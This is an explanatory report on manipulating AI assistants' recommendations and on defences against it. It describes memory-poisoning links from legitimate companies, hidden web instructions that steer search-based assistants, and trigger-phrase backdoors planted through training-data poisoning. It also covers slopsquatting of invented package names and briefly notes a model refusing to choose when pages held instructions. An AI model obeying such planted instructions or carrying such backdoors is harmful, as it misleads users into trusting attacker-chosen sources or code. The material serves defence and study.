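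Microsoft's security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts written to steer an assistant (their introduction says "over 50"). The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

All 31 companies were legitimate businesses, and one was a security company. One prompt promoted a domain easily confused with a well-known website. The most aggressive prompts were designed to save whole passages of advertising in the assistant's memory. The researchers traced the technique to free tools that website owners can install, which helps explain why companies in unrelated industries used such similar requests.

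Some accounts give the wrong number of companies. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, which has an AI-written summary, says the finding implicated over 50 companies. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* correctly reports 50 as the number of prompts.

These prompts show that people tried to steer assistants, but not whether it worked. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the buttons, how often an assistant saved the note or whether any recommendation changed. Its researchers showed an assistant saving such a note about a fictional website, but they say the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer occurs in Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot. The links also came from email, so they don't show how common these buttons are on websites.

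A saved note to trust a company's website might also benefit strangers. Microsoft points out that many of the websites had comment sections or forums, and an assistant that trusts a site may also trust what visitors post there.

Microsoft classifies the technique as prompt injection, while Schneier (2026), in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, compares it to search engine optimisation. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the companies were advertising, but did so through an instruction that the user didn't knowingly give. The method matters more for defence, because an assistant should refuse such an instruction even if the company really is trustworthy. Search Engine Journal considers it unclear whether AI companies will penalise businesses that do this.

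### Planted training data

An attacker could also try to influence a model before anyone uses it by planting documents in its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents it takes to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase.

Researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise.

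An attacker needed no more planted documents to compromise the largest models in this study than the smallest, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack.

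Planting a recommendation would probably be much harder than making a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. An ordinary user would be unlikely to type the trigger, so the recommendation would have to appear in answers to everyday questions. It would also have to compete with every genuine document that names the right package. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues got similar results for two more precise behaviours, switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests, but both still needed a trigger. They leave open whether more complex behaviour would take more documents.

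The backdoor would also have to survive the further training that companies do before releasing a model, which Souly and colleagues did not test. In one experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor that switched the language to German. The researchers also put their documents directly into the training data, whereas an outsider would have to publish them and hope that a company collected and kept them.

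Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues that comes closer to a planted recommendation. In that study, as few as 100 planted examples made a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative, which resembles biasing it against a brand. But the examples were in the data for instruction tuning, a later stage of training, and an attacker might need to infiltrate a contractor to reach that data.

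Chen and colleagues found scam addresses in generated code, and these appeared without a trigger. If the addresses came from training data, scammers got harmful recommendations into a model, perhaps without trying to influence one. The companies that train the models don't publish this data, so outsiders can't count how many documents it took.

### Signs that an operator can look for

An operator who notices a strange recommendation can narrow down its source by asking the same question in a new conversation with saved memory turned off, then again with search and document retrieval turned off as well. If the recommendation disappears at one of these steps, the likely source is whatever the operator just turned off. Each step needs several runs because a model's answers vary.

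**Search results.** The operator should record every page the assistant reads, including those it doesn't cite. Nestaas and colleagues showed that an instruction on one page can promote a different page. In 80% of the successful cases, Bing Copilot didn't mention the page that contained the instruction.

The clearest sign of a planted instruction is text that the model receives but a visitor can't see. It isn't proof, because websites also hide text legitimately, for example in menus that open with a click and descriptions for blind users. An attacker can also leave the text visible, so a scan for hidden text won't find every instruction. Another possible sign is an assistant that suddenly refuses to choose between products, as Claude 3 Opus did when several pages contained instructions.

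False claims are harder to spot. An operator should be suspicious if a recommendation depends on a single page, on several pages that repeat the same original source, or on the seller's own website. Numbers that don't match the product's specifications are another warning sign.

To test a suspect page, the operator can remove it and ask the question again. If the recommendation changes, the page probably influenced it, although removing an accurate page could also change the recommendation. The operator can also reorder the sources, because a recommendation that depends on their order has weak support.

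Someone may have planted a package in a library's documentation if the assistant has only recently begun to recommend it and it appears in just a few new or edited documents. The operator can check by comparing those documents with the versions that the library's maintainers publish. This comparison would have exposed the planted documents in Ye and colleagues' study, because they were clean documents with text added.

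**Saved memory.** Most assistants let users see and delete saved notes, so this source is the easiest to inspect. The main sign of steering is a note the user doesn't remember requesting that praises a company or calls it trustworthy.

Security staff can also search emails, chat messages and web records for links that open an assistant with a request already filled in, especially one about remembering or trusting a source. Microsoft has published such searches for use in its own security products. A link in an email shows only that someone tried to plant a note in the assistant's memory, and a recorded click shows that the user opened the link. To know that the assistant saved the note, the operator has to find it there.

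Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give its sources. This may reveal the cause, but a reasonable explanation doesn't rule out manipulation, because hidden text can include an instruction not to mention the text itself.

If a recommendation still appears when memory, search and document retrieval are turned off, the model probably learned it in training. This doesn't prove that anyone planted it, because models also learn honest mistakes and popular preferences.

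Routine tests may miss a backdoor, since Souly and colleagues' models behaved normally without the trigger phrase. A stronger sign of a backdoor is an exact phrase that reliably changes the recommendation when similar phrases do not. The operator should save the full prompt and send it to the model's developer, who can search the training data for the phrase.

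## Deciding how far to trust a name or a source

A warning sign rarely proves that a recommendation is bad, so someone has to judge how likely it is to be bad and whether that justifies a check, a question to the user or a refusal. Operators make this decision when they investigate an answer, and an assistant's designers make it in advance for every package, website or command the assistant names.

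### A real package that is the wrong answer

Suppose the developer who wanted to read tables from PDF files gets the answer `pip install tabula`. The package exists, but its PyPI page, *tabula*, describes it only as "Ascii table". According to Schipper (2026) in *Slopsquatting*, it formats tables as plain text, has no connection with PDF files, and was last released in November 2012. The developer wanted *tabula-py*, which its PyPI page describes as a tool for reading tables from PDFs.

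The packages `tabula` and `tabula-py` are easy to confuse because a program that uses `tabula-py` imports a module called `tabula`. According to tabula-py's *FAQ*, the two conflict, and anyone who has installed `tabula` must remove it before installing `tabula-py`. Ecosyste.ms' *Projects* lists 32,992 downloads of `tabula` in a month, more than 13 years after its last release. Some of those downloads probably came from people who wanted `tabula-py`, the PDF tool, but the count doesn't show how many.

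Judging a recommendation means answering four separate questions.

| Question | Answer for `tabula` | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Does the name exist? | Yes | The registry |
| Is it the thing the user meant? | No | The package's description and the intended project's own documentation |
| Who controls it now? | Unclear, as its files have no provenance record | Publishing records and links from the official project |
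| Is it safe? | Nothing suggests harm, but that isn't proof | The code and what it does when it runs |

Provenance is evidence of who published something and whether that is the publisher the user has in mind. PyPI added provenance records long after 2012, so their absence from a release that old isn't suspicious.

A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next. The former arts charity's domain exists and is the address that people meant, but a stranger controls it. The lawyer still controls the hacked law practice's website, but its contents aren't safe. A registry lookup answers only the first question, whether the name exists. PyPI describes itself as "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them".

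*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested how much a lookup misses. The study combined a lookup with a classifier trained to recognise suspicious packages from their names and registry details, and ran both on a small model's answers to 300 Python requests, about a third of them adversarial. The system flagged 179 mentions of packages, and 90 of those packages, including `tabula`, were already on PyPI.

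Raj and Sahu count those 90 as invented names that a lookup alone would have let through. Many probably weren't invented, because the system took names from import statements as well as install commands. Six names (`pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`) account for 54 of the 90 flags, and each is the correct module name for the well-known package the user probably wanted. The line `import tabula` is correct in a program, but it is dangerous for a person or an agent to use that module name in an install command.

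A registry lookup can also reject a good name. Schipper checked 34 package names from a month of coding agents' install commands, and the only one missing from the registries was Schipper's unpublished tool. Schipper's first script had wrongly extracted three ordinary English words as package names, and the registries had packages under all three.

### What 95% confidence should mean

An assistant is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the recommendations it makes with 95% confidence, 95% should be right and safe. A model that is 95% sure `tabula` exists may be well calibrated about existence, but someone who wants to read a PDF needs the probability that `tabula` is the right package and safe to install.

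The usual measure is the expected calibration error. An evaluator groups recommendations by confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were good, and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all recommendations × size of its gap)

Suppose an assistant gives 100 recommendations at 95% confidence, of which 85 are good, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 58 are good. The gaps between its confidence and the share of good recommendations are 10 and 2 percentage points, so the calibration error is their average, 6 points.

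An assistant that attaches 90% confidence to every recommendation and is right 90% of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence can't be used to tell good recommendations from bad ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for good, 0 for bad), also rewards giving higher confidence to good recommendations than to bad ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does.

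*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes a detector that gives each suspicious package a probability instead of a yes-or-no flag. A name missing from PyPI gets about 98%. A package that is less than 180 days old and lists no author gets 30%. A company could then send anything above 20% to a person for review and block only what exceeds 90%.

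The 30% is the researchers' own estimate, and they expect to correct it with experience. They give it the same weight as ten observations, so if 20 such packages in a row turned out to be sound, the estimate would fall to 10%.

Hillah and colleagues tested the detector on 1,734 programs from six models and found a calibration error of 2.9 points among the flagged programs. This is weak support for the 30% confidence level. The test counted every package on PyPI as genuine, so all ten flags at that level counted as wrong, but they were too few to raise the overall error much. The 98% level did well largely because the detector and the answer key relied on the same kind of registry lookup.

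### Why a model's stated confidence is a poor guide

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model how sure it is. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that the average confidence stated by the models it audited was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. The worst failures occurred when other measurements showed that the model was very uncertain.

Results depend heavily on the task and the model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 models, and two of them had better Brier scores than the human tester. But the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several did worse than calibrated guessing. Newer models weren't always better, so an operator can't assume that an upgrade improves calibration.

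Models' internal signals seem to contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a signal inside models that tracks whether an answer is right but is almost unrelated to stated confidence. Stated confidence became more accurate when adjusted to match this signal. The adjustment requires access to a model's internal workings, which most customers of commercial assistants don't have.

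None of these tests covered packages or links. To use an assistant's stated confidence, an operator needs a record of how often its past recommendations at each confidence level were good. If only 80% of the recommendations it made with 95% confidence were good, a new one made with 95% confidence has about an 80% chance of being good.

### How models weigh sources

An assistant that reads several pages also has to decide which to believe when they disagree. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 pairs of real web passages with opposite answers to a contentious question, then recorded which passage the model's answer followed. Models followed a passage considerably more often after small edits made it look more relevant to the question. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had no effect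 or made the passage less persuasive.

Those models are now old, and Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models couldn't have judged the publisher. More recent studies name the source.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (*Whose Facts Win?*, 2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people and places. The models generally preferred government bodies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. Because these were forced choices between fictional sources, they show that the models tend to favour institutions, but not that they can recognise a trustworthy website.

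Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested how models respond when a source contradicts their memory. They asked 13 models a question with a numerical answer, told them that a particular news site gave a different figure, and asked again. The models changed their answers almost as much for unreliable sites as for reliable ones. The correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change was 0.03 overall, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with a site's popularity was also tiny, at 0.07.

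A source could also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. GPT-5 kept its correct answers 92% of the time when a source contradicted them, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only 53% of the time. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false claims, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. GPT-5 was among the newest models in the study, so current models may differ.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) included more recent models. In its fictional scenarios, two sources disagreed, and one had a better record (right in 7 of 8 earlier reports, against 4 of 8). The researchers asked the models which source had been more reliable and, separately, which claim to believe. They then swapped the two records and measured how often the models' choice of claim switched accordingly. They also tested whether it made a difference if reports came from separate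 observations or a shared one.

| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of separate observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
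| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |

All six models could say which source was better, but only some acted on it. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that explains source quality sensibly also used it to choose its answer. The table isn't a ranking, because the disputed questions had no correct answer and eight past reports are weak evidence. When the researchers added a trusted record that settled the question, each of the six models chose correctly at least 96% of the time.

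Models can also miss faults in one source when they combine it with others. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, inserted impossible statistics into one of four conflicting messages. When six models reviewed the suspect claim alone, they nearly always detected the clearest case, an impossibly narrow margin of error. When they combined the four messages, impossible statistics increased the message's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

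### Can instructions fix this?

Telling a model to consider its sources sometimes helps. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that having models rate a source's reliability first strengthened the correlation between reliability and the size of the change, but only to 0.09. In *ConflictScore* (2026), a similar step raised one model's accuracy only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

More specific instructions had larger effects in Zhang and colleagues' study. Restating the facts about each source raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points for Qwen3.5-27B. Organising those facts by source and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.4 points. The same help barely changed this measure for a smaller Qwen model.

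Instructions can also make a model too suspicious. When Pradhan and Goley told models exactly which statistical checks to make, Claude Opus 4.5 relied less on the impossible statistics, but also less on valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this "blanket skepticism", which is a little strong, because Opus's reliance fell about twice as much for the impossible statistics, and GPT-5.4 lost much less trust in the valid ones. An assistant told to distrust packages may likewise start warning about sound ones.

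### When two sources count as one

Agreement between sources is useful only if they are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make the same error in the other more likely. Two independent sources that are each wrong 10% of the time will both be wrong about 1% of the time, but if the second copied the first, both will be wrong 10% of the time.

A reader can check whether two sources are independent by tracing each claim to its origin and asking who could have changed both. One person can write a package's README, registry description and website, so their agreement shows only that the publisher is consistent. Two tutorials may give the same install command because both writers copied it from the same page. A tutorial is better evidence if its writer ran the command and shows the result, because that is a separate observation.

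A source that repeats someone else's evidence for one claim can still provide independent evidence for another. Schipper took `tabula` from Raj and Sahu's examples, so Schipper's article is not further evidence that models wrongly recommend the package. But Schipper also looked it up on PyPI, which is independent evidence of what the package is.

Repeating a claim can make models favour it even when no additional source supports it. Schuster and colleagues tested models on conflicting claims from a government source and a less trusted social media account. Showing the account's claim twice shifted the models' preferences towards it by an average of 30 points, enough to reverse their original preference for the government source. The shift was 34 points when two different accounts made the claim separately, but only 6 points when the claim appeared once with both accounts listed as its sources.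 The models therefore responded mainly to the repeated text, which an attacker could exploit by publishing the same false claim on several pages.

Some newer models do better when the text makes clear where each report came from, though real web pages seldom make this so clear. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 points, while replacing a copied report with one from a separate observation changed them by 58.7 points. GPT-6 Sol's result depended on the arrangement, with an effect of 42.3 points in this test and only 0.7 in the one shown in the table.

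A second model isn't an independent check either. Churilov tested five models from four companies, and all five invented the same 104 names (corrected from 127). Raj and Sahu took 85 requests that a small Llama model had failed and gave them to a larger model from the same family, which failed on 71 (84%). They recommend using a model from another family, but they didn't test one. Some of the 71 may have been correct import statements that the detector wrongly flagged both times.

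### Memory or search?

A model that answers from memory can invent a name, often one that belongs to nobody. If it searches instead, it can repeat a name that an attacker planted, which leads to something the attacker controls. Search can therefore produce fewer wrong names and still cause more harm if attackers are targeting the subject.

Search can also make a model more confident in its mistakes. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Qwen model on general-knowledge questions. It answered 15.5% correctly from memory and 43.1% after training to use search. But on the questions it got wrong either way, its average confidence rose from 88% to 95%. In a separate test on mathematics, training the model to run code lowered its confidence in wrong answers from 97% to 89%. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools' feedback, because search results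 can be wrong or irrelevant, whereas running a program gives a definite result.

Training that rewarded accurate confidence reduced the calibration error of small search models by up to 68%. Search does not always harm calibration. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tested models on forecasting, found that search helped with economics and sport but often made no difference or did harm in politics and technology. It also cites a study in which search improved calibration on general questions.

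Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models handled outside claims best on subjects they already knew well. A model is most likely to invent a name when dealing with an obscure library, and it may also be least able to reject a bad page about one.

An assistant does best to take candidates from memory or search, then check each one against a different source. It can't tell from memory who controls a name today. In the PDF example, a search might return a page recommending some package. The assistant could then look up the package's description and publishing history in the registry, and see whether the project's official site links to it. Neither check relies on the page from the search, although an attacker who controls the package can write its description.

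Disagreement between the assistant's memory and a search result is a good reason to check further. If the two agree, that is reassuring only if they are independent, and they may not be, because the page the search found may have been in the assistant's training data.

### A worked decision

The value of a check depends on the risk, the cost of checking and the cost of a mistake. The figures in this example are assumptions that illustrate the method, not measurements:

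- One candidate package in 1,000 is malicious.
- A warning sign, such as a very recent registration, appears on 80% of malicious packages and 2% of sound ones.
- A check costs $5 and always catches a malicious package.
- Installing a malicious package costs $2,000.

Out of 100,000 packages, 100 are malicious and 80 of those show the sign. So do 1,998 of the 99,900 sound packages. A package with the sign therefore has an 80 in 2,078 chance of being malicious:

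risk given the sign = (0.001 × 0.80) ÷ (0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 3.8%

A package with the sign is about 38 times as likely to be malicious as an average package, but about 96% of packages with the sign are not malicious. Among packages without it, about 0.02% are malicious.

Checking a package is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. For a $5 check and a $2,000 loss, the break-even risk is $5 ÷ $2,000, or 0.25%. The average package's risk of 0.1% is too low to justify the check, but a package with the sign is worth checking because its risk is well above 0.25%.

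| Policy for 100,000 packages | Checks | Malicious packages installed | Total cost | Cost per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 100 | $200,000 | $2.00 |
| Check everything | 100,000 | 0 | $500,000 | $5.00 |
| Check only packages with the sign | 2,078 | 20 | $50,390 | $0.50 |

Blocking every package with the sign would save the $10,390 spent on checks but reject 1,998 sound packages. That would be worthwhile only if losing a sound package cost less than about $5.20.

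Different assumptions can reverse the decision. If a compromise cost $100,000, the break-even risk would be 0.005%, and even packages without the sign would be worth checking. If only one package in 100,000 were malicious, the risk with the sign would be 0.04%, too low to justify the check. If attackers learned to avoid the sign and it appeared on only 10% of malicious packages, checking the flagged ones would still be worthwhile. But 90 of the 100 malicious packages would go unchecked, and the average cost would rise to $1.90, only slightly less than the cost of checking nothing.

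Combining warning signs requires the same care as combining sources. Two independent signs of this strength would raise the risk to about 62%. But a recent registration and a single release often occur together because a package is new, so treating them as independent would greatly exaggerate the risk. Hillah and colleagues avoid this by using only the highest probability of the signs present.

The example also shows why a single confidence figure can be misleading. A recommendation with 95% confidence leaves a 5% chance that something is wrong, which is 20 times the break-even risk. A security check may be unnecessary if nearly all of that 5% is the chance of a harmless mix-up like `tabula`, but it is worthwhile if even a tenth is the chance of malicious code. An assistant therefore needs to estimate separately whether a package is the right one and whether it is safe.

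### Choosing what to do with a doubtful name

An assistant has five main choices, and each has a cost.

| Choice | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | The meaning is clear and the risk is low | The user gets no warning if the assistant is wrong |
| Recommend with evidence | The user can judge the evidence | The answer is longer, and an attacker may have supplied the evidence |
| Check first | The risk is above the break-even point | The check takes time and may answer only one of the four questions |
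| Ask the user | The request has two plausible meanings | The user has to stop and may not know the answer |
| Decline | The risk is high and no check can settle it | The user loses a possibly sound package |

In the PDF example, the assistant could recommend `tabula-py`, link to its documentation and mention that `tabula` is a different package. A clarifying question would make sense if the developer had typed `tabula` without saying what it was for. But asking the developer whether a package is safe wouldn't help, because the developer probably can't answer.

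Warnings leave the choice to the user, but with the numbers above, a warning on every package with the sign would be wrong about 25 times for each time it was right. Users who see that many false alarms may learn to ignore warnings, including the correct ones. It's better to use a weak sign to trigger an automatic check, and to warn the user only if the check finds something specific.

A new package from a single honest author is also more prone to false alarms, because it can look much like an attacker's, with a recent registration, few releases and little description. If assistants avoid every such package, new projects will find it harder to gain the users and history that would make them look trustworthy. About 82% of the information that Raj and Sahu's classifier used came from the number of maintainers and whether the package linked to GitHub. An honest author's package may lack that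 link, which an attacker can easily add. Hillah and colleagues' 30% suits new packages better than a block, because it sends them for review without treating them as malicious.

Models may not ask or decline unless their designers make them. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with "Can't be answered" as an option. Nothing in the text showed which claim was true, but most of the 13 models still chose a side in most cases. When the claims had no named source, the average probability the models gave to "Can't be answered" ranged from 0.2% to 59.4%.

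Declining has another drawback if the user still needs the package, because they may turn to a search engine or another assistant and find the same doubtful name without any warning. The assistant can reduce this risk by explaining which of the four questions it couldn't answer and where the user could find the answers.

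## Preventing bad recommendations in the model, at the registry and at installation

A bad recommendation usually passes through a model, an agent, a registry and an installer before any code runs, and it can be stopped at each stage. Defences in the model mostly reduce the number of invented names. They do little about existing names that belong to attackers, so the later stages have to catch those.

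### Retrieval, self-correction and fine-tuning

Spracklen and colleagues tested three model-side defences on Python tasks.

The retrieval method used the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI. A model wrote questions that each package could help answer, which produced about 65,000 short statements linking a package to a subject. For each coding request, a search program found the five closest statements and added them to the prompt.

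In self-correction, the model answers and then judges whether the packages it named are real. If it rejects one, it answers again with an instruction to avoid that name. The process runs for up to five rounds.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on selected examples. Here the examples were the models' own earlier answers, with the invented names removed.

| Defence | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, invented share | CodeLlama 7B, invented share |
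|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-correction | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Self-correction works only if the model can detect the package names it has invented. CodeLlama tended to label every package valid, so the method barely helped. Fine-tuning removed more invented names than any other method but made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's success rate on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%.

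The gains were smaller in Rust. Zheng and colleagues gave three open models the five most relevant crates for each task, which changed the models' rates of invented crates by between −1.9 and +0.3 percentage points. Self-correction lowered the rates by 2.2 to 3.3 points. These figures may understate the benefit, because many of the crates the study counted as invented were real modules, which neither defence was meant to remove.

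Another approach, unlearning, trains a model to stop producing particular package names. Churilov describes a version that uses the registry to label names as real or invented. If an attacker registered an invented name before the training, this method would label it as real and would not train the model to stop producing it.

### Editing a small part of the model

Model editing is meant to give the benefit of fine-tuning with a much smaller change to the model. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called BOUND. It first measures which parts of a model most affect how likely it is to choose invented package names over real ones, then attaches small trainable add-ons to the five parts with the most influence. Training makes real names more likely and invented names less likely, and penalises other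 changes in behaviour. The process took under two minutes, and the add-ons averaged 731 kilobytes.

The researchers edited three open models using 50 prompts at a time, then tested them on other prompts. All the prompts were difficult ones that had produced an invented name in more than half of the model's attempts. The share of names that were invented fell from 44.2% to 15.3% on average.

BOUND edited the models using prompts that asked for lists of packages, and it helped less with other tasks. The share of invented packages fell from 33.4% to 22.0% in install commands, and only from 26.2% to 22.8% in complete programs. An operator who tested BOUND only on package lists would therefore overestimate how much it helps people who ask for code.

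Some rival methods produced fewer invented names but also few or no real ones. After editing with an older method called ROME, Llama 3.1 gave no names at all in its install commands. Fine-tuning on the same 50 prompts had almost the same result for two of the three models. This is not a fair test of fine-tuning in general, since Spracklen and colleagues used about 560,000 examples.

### Why a silent model looks perfect

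The broken version of Llama 3.1 would rank first on hallucination rate alone, because a model that names no packages cannot invent any. Djire and colleagues designed their package utility score to prevent this.

For each task, they build a reference set from the package behind the task and the real packages with the most similar official descriptions. Precision is the share of the model's names that are in the set, and recall is the share of the set that the model named. The score combines them:

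utility = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference set holds five packages and the model recommends four, two of which are in the set. Precision is 50%, recall is 40% and utility is about 44%. If the model recommends nothing, its utility is zero.

Average utility was 15.5% with one package in the set and 4.3% with ten, because the models seldom named many of the ten. Scores are therefore comparable only when the sets are the same size. Djire and colleagues also tried using the packages that the same model imported when it wrote code for the task as the set. That raised average utility to 21.0%, but the score then partly measures whether a model's choices are consistent, and a model can consistently choose a poor package.

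### Seven defences compared

Djire and colleagues tested retrieval, self-correction and five ways of changing how a model chooses its words. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it gives each possible next token a probability. The five methods use those probabilities differently:

- **Greedy decoding** always takes the most probable token.
- **Contrastive decoding** favours tokens that a stronger model rates much more highly than a weaker one does.
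- **DoLa** makes a similar comparison between the late and early layers of a single model.
- **ALCD** applies DoLa's comparison only where the model is uncertain.
- **Nudging** lets a second model choose the token when the main model is unsure.

The table shows the invented share of names, averaged over the eight small open models so that each counts equally.

| Defence | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust | All four |
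|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% | 29.7% |
| Retrieval | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Greedy decoding | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 25.6% |
| Self-correction | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% | 25.6% |
| Nudging | 18.9% | 18.5% | 33.0% | 35.7% | 26.5% |
| Contrastive decoding | 24.4% | 24.8% | 33.5% | 36.5% | 29.8% |
| ALCD | 27.6% | 29.3% | 39.3% | 39.0% | 33.8% |
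| DoLa | 32.3% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 38.0% |

Djire and colleagues say that retrieval cut the Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. The 24.7% is a pooled rate, whereas each model counts equally in the table.

Retrieval had the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but in JavaScript it made seven of the eight models worse. The researchers suspect the npm search index or its settings but have not found the cause. Anyone adding retrieval to an assistant should therefore test each language separately.

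The best defence also depended on the model. Self-correction gave Llama 8B its lowest rate of invented package names in all four languages, but it raised DeepSeek 6.7B's rate in three of them. DoLa's poor average comes largely from the two DeepSeek models. In Python, for example, they invented 79% and 87% of the package names they gave under DoLa.

Greedy decoding had the best balance of fewer inventions and higher utility among the defences that the researchers ranked on both. Retrieval was not one of them. Greedy decoding is also easy to try because it only requires changing a setting. But a model that always takes the most probable token gives the same answer to the same prompt, so an attacker can predict its remaining inventions more easily.

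### When the prompt already contains a false name

All these defences did much worse when the user's request named a package that didn't exist. Without a defence, the average share of invented packages rose from 29.7% to 73.2%. The paper's abstract describes the increase as "up to 45 percentage points", but its detailed results include larger ones, such as a 74-point rise for Gemma 4B in JavaScript, from 14.6% to 88.6%.

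Retrieval and self-correction had the lowest rates of invented package names in 29 of the 32 combinations, but models still invented about 60% of names on average with either defence. The lowest rate was 11.4%, from Gemma 4B with retrieval in Python. The five decoding methods were unreliable because none checks whether a package exists, and a false name in the prompt makes the model more likely to recommend it.

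An agent that reads an install command for a nonexistent package is in a similar position to the models in these tests. Because the tests put the false name in the user's request, they don't measure how often the same name in a README would mislead a model. But they suggest that a low error rate on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how an assistant will handle a faulty document.

### Restricting output to listed names

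The defences so far make invented names less likely. PackMonitor, from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, makes them impossible in one setting.

PackMonitor checks the model's output for `pip install`. After that command, it allows only tokens that could still lead to a name on a fixed list. If the list held only `numpy` and `pandas` and the model had written `pan`, the only possible continuation would be `das`. The name can end only where a listed name ends. PackMonitor then lifts the restriction, so it doesn't affect explanations or ordinary code.

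The tests used a list of 706,618 package names from PyPI. PackMonitor reduced the share of package names that were invented from between 3.25% and 8.39% to zero in five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, an increase of at most 0.6 seconds. HumanEval scores didn't change, perhaps because those short problems seldom call for an install command.

CodeLlama named 1,514 packages with PackMonitor and 1,004 without it, so its lower share of invented packages did not come from naming fewer packages. Retrieval and self-correction together cut CodeLlama's share of invented packages to 1.30%, but also cut the number of packages it named to 231.

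PackMonitor has three main limits:

- The researchers tested it only on `pip install` commands in chat. It doesn't yet cover dependency files or an agent's full workflow.
- It needs access to the model's token probabilities while the model is writing, which customers of a hosted assistant don't normally have.
- A listed name can still be wrong or malicious. If PackMonitor blocks an invented name, the model has to write some other name, and nothing ensures that this one suits the task.

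PackMonitor's protection depends on the list of packages it uses. If an attacker has registered an invented name and the list is a fresh copy of PyPI, PackMonitor will let the model recommend the attacker's package. A copy from several months earlier would exclude that package, but also every legitimate package published since. A list of reviewed packages is safer still, but the protection then comes mainly from the review.

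### Searching before fetching

Spira and colleagues recommend that agents always search for a project or skill before fetching it. In their tests, Cursor CLI was far more accurate when it searched first, although differences between models and requests may explain part of that.

Two proposed defenses are to show the agent examples of good plans, or to change the tool that fetches files so that it won't run until the agent has searched. The second is more dependable because the model can't skip the search. But a search can also return an attacker's page, so the agent still needs to confirm the result through the project's official site.

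Sean Park (2025) of the security company Trend Micro tested coding agents with search tools in *Slopsquatting: Hallucination in Coding Agents and Vibe Coding*. He gave 100 programming tasks to 11 models, then ran the ten tasks that produced the most invented package names through Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor. Claude Code and Codex CLI roughly halved the number of invented names. Cursor, with tools for searching the web and current documentation, invented even fewer, but it sometimes took a name from JavaScript and used it in Python.

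This test was small, and its tasks were unusual. A model wrote them under instructions to require libraries less than a year old, and it seems to have made some of those libraries up. In three of the five example tasks that Park prints, every missing package had been requested in the task itself. The agents' errors therefore came partly from obeying a false request, much like those of the models in the hostile tests by Djire and colleagues.

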